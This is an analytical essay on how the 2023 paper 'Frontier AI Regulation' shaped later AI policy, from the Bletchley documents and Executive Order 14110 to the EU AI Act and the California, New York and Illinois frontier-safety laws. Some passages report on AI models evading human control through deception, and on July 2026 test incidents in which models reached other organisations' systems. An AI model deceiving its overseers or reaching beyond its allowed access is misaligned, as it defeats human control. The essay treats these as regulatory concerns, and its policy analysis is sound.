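Toby Shevlane and colleagues used the term "frontier AI" before Anderljung and colleagues did, in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (May 2023). They meant models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues quoted this definition in a footnote, recommended the earlier paper as a longer treatment of dangerous-capability evaluations, and thanked Shevlane for feedback. An official who wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities could have taken both the term and the test from the earlier paper.

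Witnesses discussed licensing at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, seven weeks before the paper appeared, and the paper cites that hearing. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval system for frontier models, lists prominent people who publicly supported approval, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and RAND's Jason Matheny, whom Anderljung and colleagues quoted. Some of the listed statements came after the paper, such as Dario Amodei's Senate testimony later in July and a framework that two senators published in September. But the idea was already so prominent in Washington that both could have come about without the paper.

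"Frontier AI Regulation" took its definition of a foundation model, including the phrase "trained on broad data", from an earlier report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. Any later document that uses the phrase may have taken it from the Stanford report rather than from the paper.

Officials had also started work on standards and testing. The paper's footnotes mention an American framework for managing AI risk, a British hub for AI standards, and a request from the European Commission for technical standards to support the AI Act. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *From Principles to Rules* that the British government's focus had shifted towards frontier AI in early 2023. A civil servant could therefore have written a document that agreed with much of "Frontier AI Regulation" without having read it.

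### Did the leading companies adopt the paper's definition?

On 26 July 2023, 20 days after the paper came out, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. All but Anthropic had employees among the paper's authors. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), does not cite the paper, but credits the American and British governments, the European Union and two international groupings with important earlier work.

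The companies also defined the central term differently. The Forum defined frontier models as large, versatile models whose abilities exceed those of the best models so far, without mentioning danger. This definition is closer to Shevlane's, and to the one some of the paper's authors preferred, than to the one the paper adopted. Read literally, it also excludes every model already on the market, because none of them can exceed the most advanced one.

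The Forum's plans overlap more with the paper. The Forum's members said they would identify best practices, share information with governments and build a public library of tests for frontier models. The paper's plan for safety standards also began with practices that companies had tried out. But the members did not propose licences or a regulator with power to punish them. Companies with a common interest in avoiding accidents could have thought of the Forum's programme without the paper.

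In a report for Fortune, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation that wanted to help craft new rules, and as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". If he was right, the Forum is a better example of the industry influence that Anderljung and colleagues warned about than of the scheme they proposed.

### Where did the British government get its definition?

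The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies, five days before it held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guide defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that handle many different tasks and are at least as capable as today's best. The relevant parts of four definitions are easiest to compare side by side.

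| Text | Date | What makes a model "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", and different from other models |
| "Frontier AI Regulation" | 6 July 2023 | "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July 2023 | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
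| British government | October 2023 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The British definition looks like an edited version of the Forum's. Both include the words "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and the British text adds "match or" so that the definition no longer excludes every existing model. The British definition also shares the words "highly capable" with the paper, but they are common enough that this could be a coincidence. The paper had defined frontier models by their potential for danger, and the British government left that out.

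Officials knew they could have chosen a different definition. In a paper for the summit, GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, referred to "the government's chosen definition" and mentioned dangerous capabilities separately, as something that such systems can exhibit. GO-Science did its research between April and September 2023, so it had started well before "Frontier AI Regulation" came out in July. It thanked more than 50 experts, so it also had plenty of other advice.

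The guide's definition of dangerous capabilities is closer to the paper's wording. It describes them as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident". The July version of "Frontier AI Regulation" refers to significant physical harm, or worldwide disruption, "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". The guide's phrase may come from the paper, but people who write about AI risk routinely divide it into misuse and accidents, and the paper's sentence cites two earlier works, one of them Shevlane's.

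### How much of the British guide came from the paper?

The guide sets out nine processes for companies, and several of them resemble the duties in "Frontier AI Regulation". It says developers should assess risks both before building a model and before releasing it, have outsiders test it, keep monitoring it after release, and repeat the assessment if they give it new tools. The guide recommends early assessments because a dangerous model can leak, or do harm while the company is using it internally. Anderljung and colleagues had made the same argument for a development licence. The guide also says that reporting increases "government visibility into frontier AI development and deployment", which is close to the paper's phrase "visibility into frontier AI development".

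However, the guide gives another source for most of its list. It says that leading companies had committed to six of the nine processes in July 2023. They made those commitments to the White House on 21 July. A seventh process, "responsible capability scaling", means deciding in advance which safeguards each level of risk will require. Several companies were already doing this, according to the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

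The guide suggested that developers prepare to pause if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. This went further than the paper, which had not made pausing one of its standards. The guide also recommended labels for AI-generated material and audits of training data, neither of which was among the main duties the paper proposed.

The document made none of this compulsory and stated that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It also did not say that compulsory rules were likely to follow, which suggests that the government did not share the paper's doubts about self-regulation.

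Sara Hooker, one of the paper's authors, had a part in the summit's preparations. She was on the panel that reviewed the UK Government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The panel only commented on the discussion paper, which does not claim to represent its members' views. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of licensing, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who had responded to "Frontier AI Regulation" at GovAI's webinar. Its membership is therefore about equally good evidence of influence by the paper's critics and by its authors.

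The countries at the summit then issued the Bletchley Declaration. A minister told the UK Parliament that in it they had agreed "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI" and of its risks. The only evidence linking the Declaration to the paper is their subject and date. The host government, which had already chosen its own definition of "frontier AI", had brought the term into the negotiations.

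### Did the White House borrow the paper's list of dangers?

The strongest evidence is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by three examples of what such a model might do, and all three have close counterparts in "Frontier AI Regulation".

| Danger | "Frontier AI Regulation", July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
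|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | For nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons: "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" them |
| Cyber attacks | "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" (in a footnote) | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
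| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a link. Many people worried in 2023 that a model might deceive its operators, but few would have phrased it as "through means of deception and obfuscation". Both lists also give the three dangers in the same order. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

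Anderljung and colleagues revised the paper several times, and the fourth version came out on 7 November, eight days after the White House order. But all of the phrases were already in the first version, from 6 July, so they could not have copied them from the order.

The order's drafters may still have got the list indirectly. Someone who had worked on the paper could have sent it to them, or both groups could have used an earlier text that nobody has identified. OpenAI's June 2023 comment to the NTIA had already used the same licensing examples as the paper, so wording evidently passed easily between people working on these questions. Executive orders do not name their drafters, so readers cannot tell from this one whether anyone who worked on the paper helped write it.

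The order's drafters added radiological and nuclear weapons to the paper's list of weapons and dropped the word "new", so a model that helped someone make a well-known poison would count. For cyber attacks, the order required only "powerful" operations, while the paper had required "unprecedented" capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. The drafters left out the paper's other example, personalised disinformation, perhaps because the order deals separately with synthetic content and with watermarks that identify it.

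The beginning of the order's definition is much weaker evidence of the paper's influence. It covers models trained on "broad data" that generally use "self-supervision", which means learning from data that people have not labelled. Both terms come from the Stanford definition. The order then adds a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, which the paper had not proposed.

Under the order, a model also counted if someone could easily modify it to have the dangerous skill, even if its developer had added safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues had likewise included any foundation model that fine-tuning could make severely dangerous. In an annotated edition of the order from CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre, whom the paper thanks for feedback, explained that safeguards made no difference because someone can retrain a finished model for a few hundred dollars so that it no longer refuses dangerous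 requests. His note shows that he shared the authors' view, but he was interpreting the order after its publication.

### Does the shared number prove anything?

The order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that the paper had offered as an example. This match is weaker evidence of the paper's influence than the order's wording. Anderljung and colleagues had noted that, according to existing estimates, no one had yet used 10^26 FLOP to train a model. An official who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models could have used those estimates to arrive at the same figure.

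The paper had suggested the number both as a possible threshold for regulation and as the limit of an exemption for small developers. The White House order used it as a temporary threshold for reporting, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions and began updating them regularly. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

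Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about eleven and a half days. "Frontier AI Regulation" does not propose this requirement, so the drafters must have had other sources for their rules on computation.

The number determined who had to report, so in practice it mattered more than the list of dangers. The list shows the best evidence of borrowing from the paper, but it had little immediate effect on any company.

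### Which proposals did the order take up?

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to produce guidelines for developing models safely and for testing them by trying to make them misbehave. It required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats. Both instructions fit the paper's advice to invest in standards and evaluations. But NIST was already working on standards, and one of its tasks was to extend its existing risk framework.

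Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of safety tests, and what they had done in response.

The order made the paper's idea of "regulatory visibility" more definite. The paper had left open what developers would have to declare and when, and the order settled both by including planned training runs. But in June 2023 OpenAI had publicly supported registering the most capable future models, so the basic idea had at least one other source.

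Until NIST's guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had done on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence real or virtual events through tools, or copy itself. The paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities did not include tool use or self-copying.

The order did not require developers to pass any of these tests, and this part of it did not stop a company from releasing a model after reporting an alarming result. Neither the order nor the British guide includes licensing, the proposal that drew most of the criticism.

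President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In June 2026 he signed a new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new order does not require licensing or compulsory clearance. Biden's definition had not used the word "frontier", but by 2026 the word was so common that its use in the new order is not evidence that the paper influenced it.

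### What happened at Seoul?

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments define frontier AI in almost the same words as the British government used for the Bletchley summit. Schuett and colleagues call the Seoul definition "a minor variation" of the British one and list the definition in "Frontier AI Regulation" among the alternative definitions. The wording seems to have passed from the companies' Forum to the British government and then to Seoul, without the paper's emphasis on danger. There is no evidence that the rest of the commitments came from the paper.

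By 2024, some of the paper's authors were borrowing from government documents. In their 2024 chapter, Schuett and Anderljung used a version of the Seoul definition and organised their analysis around nine safety practices, which are the nine processes from the British guide in the same order. Because they had adopted official language, a later text that resembles their work may not show the paper's influence.

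### How strong is the evidence for each document?

| Document | Best evidence of a link | Earlier or other source of the same idea | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum statement | Three of the four founders employed authors of the paper | Shevlane and colleagues, who also defined frontier models by capability | Weak |
| British definition of frontier AI | The words "highly capable" | The Forum's definition | Very weak |
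| British guide to safety processes | "Intentional misuse or accident", and similar duties | Company commitments of July 2023; Shevlane and colleagues | Weak |
| British discussion paper on risks | Hooker commented on it | Other reviewers, including critics of licensing | Weak |
| Bletchley Declaration | Subject and date only | The British government's earlier work | None found |
| US order: list of dangers | Three closely matching phrases in the same order | None found for the phrase about deception | Strong |
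| US order: 10^26 operations | The same number | Public estimates of training computation | Moderate |
| US order: reporting | Similar information for regulators | OpenAI's support for registration in June 2023 | Weak |
| Seoul commitments | The term "frontier AI" | The British definition | None found |

### What have officials and the authors said?

No American or British official is known to have said publicly that they used the paper. The case that it influenced the executive order therefore depends entirely on comparing the two texts.

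The authors have not claimed much influence for the paper either. Schuett and colleagues call "Frontier AI Regulation" the most relevant source among recent scholarship on the subject, though two of them, Schuett and Anderljung, also co-wrote it. The same introduction discusses the American order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act without crediting the paper with any of them. Modesty may explain that, or a duty to keep private advice confidential. But if Schuett and Anderljung knew that the White House had used their list of dangers, the introduction would have been a good place to mention it.

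## Which of its proposals have become law?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. These laws include much of what "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed on reporting, and some of its proposals on safety standards and outside scrutiny. None of the four requires developers to get a licence, and the US Congress has passed no comparable law.

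The state laws' agreement with the paper doesn't show that legislators drew on it. Legislators in the three states also borrowed from one another, so the laws are not three independent endorsements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's. The Illinois law generally follows both, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

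| Proposal | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Test models and reduce systemic risks; a code of practice gives details | Publish and follow a safety framework that the company writes | Same as California | Same as California |
| Registration and reporting | Notify the Commission of each model; report serious incidents | No registration; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Register the company; report critical incidents within 72 hours | File a disclosure statement; report critical incidents |
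| Outside audit | No yearly audit; the Commission can evaluate models | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under general EU rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
| Licence | No | No | No | No |
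| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; registration from November 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What must developers do in Europe?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The paper's example threshold and the one that California and New York use are both ten times higher. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before training ends, whereas the paper had left the timing open.

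The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to do this, with companies, academics and campaigners taking part. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way. This is close to the paper's plan for standards that many parties write and a government enforces. But the EU has regulated other products this way for decades, so it could have chosen this approach without the paper.

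The Commission is the existing regulator that most resembles the supervisory authority in the paper. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. But by December 2026 it had been able to fine these developers for only four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use that power.

### What did California drop?

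California came closer to the paper's plan in 2024 than it has since. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. But developers would not have needed official approval to release a model, so SB 1047 was not a licensing law.

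Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Sara Hooker made much the same objection to compute thresholds.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses 10^26 operations as its threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. It mostly requires disclosure, and it also protects employees who report dangers.

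### Who decides what is safe enough?

Under the state laws, developers largely set their own safety standards. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. "Frontier AI Regulation" gave such use as a reason to regulate models before release. The developer must follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

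The state laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but they don't set a minimum for what a company must promise. A developer with a cautious framework can therefore break the law by doing something that a rival with a vaguer framework may do legally. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts and consumer representatives to help write the standards, so the states have adopted their proposal for enforceable standards but not the process they proposed for writing them.

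Suppose that Oakmere, the invented developer of a science assistant, earns more than $500 million a year and trained its model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. In New York, it could release the model without anyone's approval once it had published its framework and a summary of its risk assessments. In the fifth month, a university group discovers that the assistant can help predict how a virus might escape vaccine immunity. Under the paper's scheme, Oakmere would have to reassess the model and restrict it. New York has no such rule, so Oakmere's duty depends on what it wrote in its framework about new discoveries. If it promised there to withdraw the model but kept selling it, it could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

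That is a small sum for a large developer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, even the $3 million maximum for a later violation is 0.015 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. New York's penalties may still matter because a lawsuit brings bad publicity, which Bullock expected to affect the leading labs. A start-up that trains a frontier model also has to report incidents, but the section on penalties names only large developers and provides no fine for a start-up that fails to report.

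New York's law counts computation from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This partly addresses the complaint that thresholds ignore work done after pre-training, but it leaves a gap when one developer publishes an open-weight model and another trains it further. Read literally, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold, so it covers neither developer if only their combined computation reaches it.

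### What will regulators hear about?

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the law sets no safety test. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. The law doesn't require it to list the company's models or planned training runs, although a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can ask for more information. New York therefore registers developers rather than models, which Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors had wanted to register in 2023.

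Other duties will produce more useful information. Large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit which of its staff can see them. The paper recommended similar protections for sensitive information. From 2028, the office will also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

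Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its most dangerous model stolen and have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. By then, a report would do little to stop copies from spreading, which was the purpose of reporting in the paper.

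A loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models under test reached other organisations' systems. Many incidents like these would probably fall outside the definition unless they involved such deception.

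The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from the model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law covers three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities in some form. It omits the fourth, disinformation, as did Biden's executive order. It also excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, which applies the principle of marginal risk. These similarities are too general to connect the law to the paper, especially since New York took some of its definitions from California.

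### Who checks the developers?

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also lets employees report concerns through a state hotline and requires companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

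Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audit as an annual audit of compliance, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine each model before release. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do, so a company with dangerous models could pass if its framework is undemanding. A company could also release several models between audits. Still, an auditor who returns every year can learn how a developer works, which a tester who has a week with a model cannot.

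The developer chooses the auditor, so the auditor's independence will depend heavily on the conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic had some influence on the audit provisions. The X Radio reported that amendments made partly to address Anthropic's concerns clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Illinois emergency officials, Republican senators and a safety group had concerns too, so the company was not simply writing its own rules. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan had expected industry influence to begin at this stage.

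The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Audits therefore had support from both parties in Illinois, though California had dropped them two years earlier.

Two California bills concern the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This plan closely resembles the voluntary scheme that Dean Ball proposed the same year. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. In those forms, neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor, but an audit law like that of Illinois needs vetted auditors.

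### What happened to licences?

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published the best-known American plan for licences in September 2023, two months after the paper. An independent body would have licensed companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The plan went further than "Frontier AI Regulation", which held that the models of 2023 did not yet justify licences. It was an outline and did not become law.

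In April 2024 four other senators, including Mitt Romney, outlined a licensing system for certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The riskier the model, the fewer people its developer could have shared it with, much as in the paper's four tiers. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The system would not have had to pass the tests.

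After the incidents of summer 2026, members of Congress proposed many ways to stop a dangerous model, but most did not choose licences. On 23 July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It grew out of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft with provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Under the bill, a government official could license the independent organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would require licences for these organisations but not for developers.

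The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order covers the same activities as the paper's two licences, but a company that needs a licence has to persuade the government before it can go ahead, so its model stays off the market if nobody knows whether it is safe. An emergency order stops the company only if the government finds the danger in time, and Anderljung and colleagues feared above all that nobody would do so.

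In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof and sent government auditors to test products. The negotiators also debated letting the government block a release and letting the company challenge that decision in federal court, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

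Anthropic's draft bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November, would make blocking a model harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. A prediction of harm would be enough, but the government would need good evidence and might have only days to collect it.

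The bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It combines a test of model size with the kind of spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended.

A few members of Congress wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation to ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy "unauthorized systems", according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. Because someone would have to authorise systems under such a law, Khanna's plan is the closest to a development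 licence among the proposals made after that summer.

### Why did licensing stall?

President Trump's opposition is part of the explanation. In September 2026 he said that existing powers were adequate, suggesting he would not sign a new law. In June he had already chosen a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). His administration also sought to weaken state rules. An executive order of December 2025 created a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and the following month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

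Congress could not agree either. Cruz and Klobuchar said in late September that there would be no committee action before the November elections, and Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. One dispute was over whether a federal law should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have imposed a three-year suspension, which Congress could renew, of state laws on how developers build models. According to Trahan's office, cited by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the suspension would have covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

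These obstacles held up every federal bill on frontier safety, however modest. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems and leave companies in charge of using it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Deadlock in Washington therefore can't explain why licensing proposals did worse than reporting requirements.

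The states are a better comparison because Congress did not stop them from acting. Three passed reporting laws and none passed a licensing law. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates favoured disclosure and outside audits. By 2025, licensing had lost its most prominent corporate supporter, and many of the academics and open-source advocates who opposed it were willing to accept reporting. Legislators could therefore pass most of the paper's other proposals without fighting over licensing, the most divisive one.

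The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes Trahan's plans to revise the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and if every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. A federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

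### How did OpenAI's position change?

OpenAI's support for licences did not last long. In 2023 Sam Altman recommended them to the Senate, and the company repeated the idea in its comment to the NTIA. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules on the gravest risks from frontier models, which was still compatible with wanting a federal licence. But in May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release, as a deployment licence does, would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

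The company then moved back towards mandatory rules. It supported the Illinois audit bill, which industry trade groups opposed, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules for developers, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The central element of OpenAI's 2023 position was that companies should need permission to release their models. A call for mandatory rules leaves this out, since a law can require a company to test its models, publish the results and report incidents, and still let it release whatever it likes. Someone who read only that OpenAI wanted regulation in both 2023 and 2026 would miss this difference.

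OpenAI's public statements fit at least two explanations for its change of position on licences. In 2023 it proposed licences for future models, and by 2025 they would have applied to products it was about to sell. A sceptic can reasonably say that the company supported the rule only until it was about to be affected. Another explanation is that the government had changed. The administration that took office in January 2025 had no intention of introducing licences, and a company that asked for them might have lost influence over the rules it could get.

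### Was self-regulation enough?

Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be a useful first step but "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". A test of this came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

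This is good evidence for the paper's view. A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge whenever it wants, and it has most reason to do so when rivals are close, which is also when the pledge matters most. A law that also bound its rivals would remove some of that pressure, at least among companies that want to sell in the same market. Anthropic gave up its promise of restraint, but its new policy added regular public reports on risk, and the company restricted access to Mythos Preview that year although no law required it to.

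Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a broader attempt at self-regulation, with Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge.

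Several of these steps, including internal audit teams and outside scrutiny, appear in the 2023 paper, but the accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it. It names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. The paper described a similar path from company practice to compulsory rules, but recommended involving academics and civil society from the start.

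The government's voluntary scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework under which officials review frontier models. Confidential testing can give officials what the paper called regulatory visibility, but it can't reassure the public, who don't know what the tests are or what happens when a model does badly.

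New York's legislators agreed with the paper that voluntary measures were not enough. In the law's findings, they acknowledged that safety frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, but complained that not all of these developers provided consistent and sufficient information. Legislators write findings to justify their laws, so the findings are weaker evidence than Anthropic's change of policy.

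It is much harder to show that the new laws work better. California's law and the EU's duties were already in force when the testing incidents came to light in July 2026. But the EU could not yet impose fines, and California's law requires no outside tests, so supporters of regulation can say that nobody had tried the stronger measures. Illinois will provide a fairer test from 2028 because its auditors' findings will be subject to publication rules, while the accord's external evaluator reports to a committee of the company's own board.
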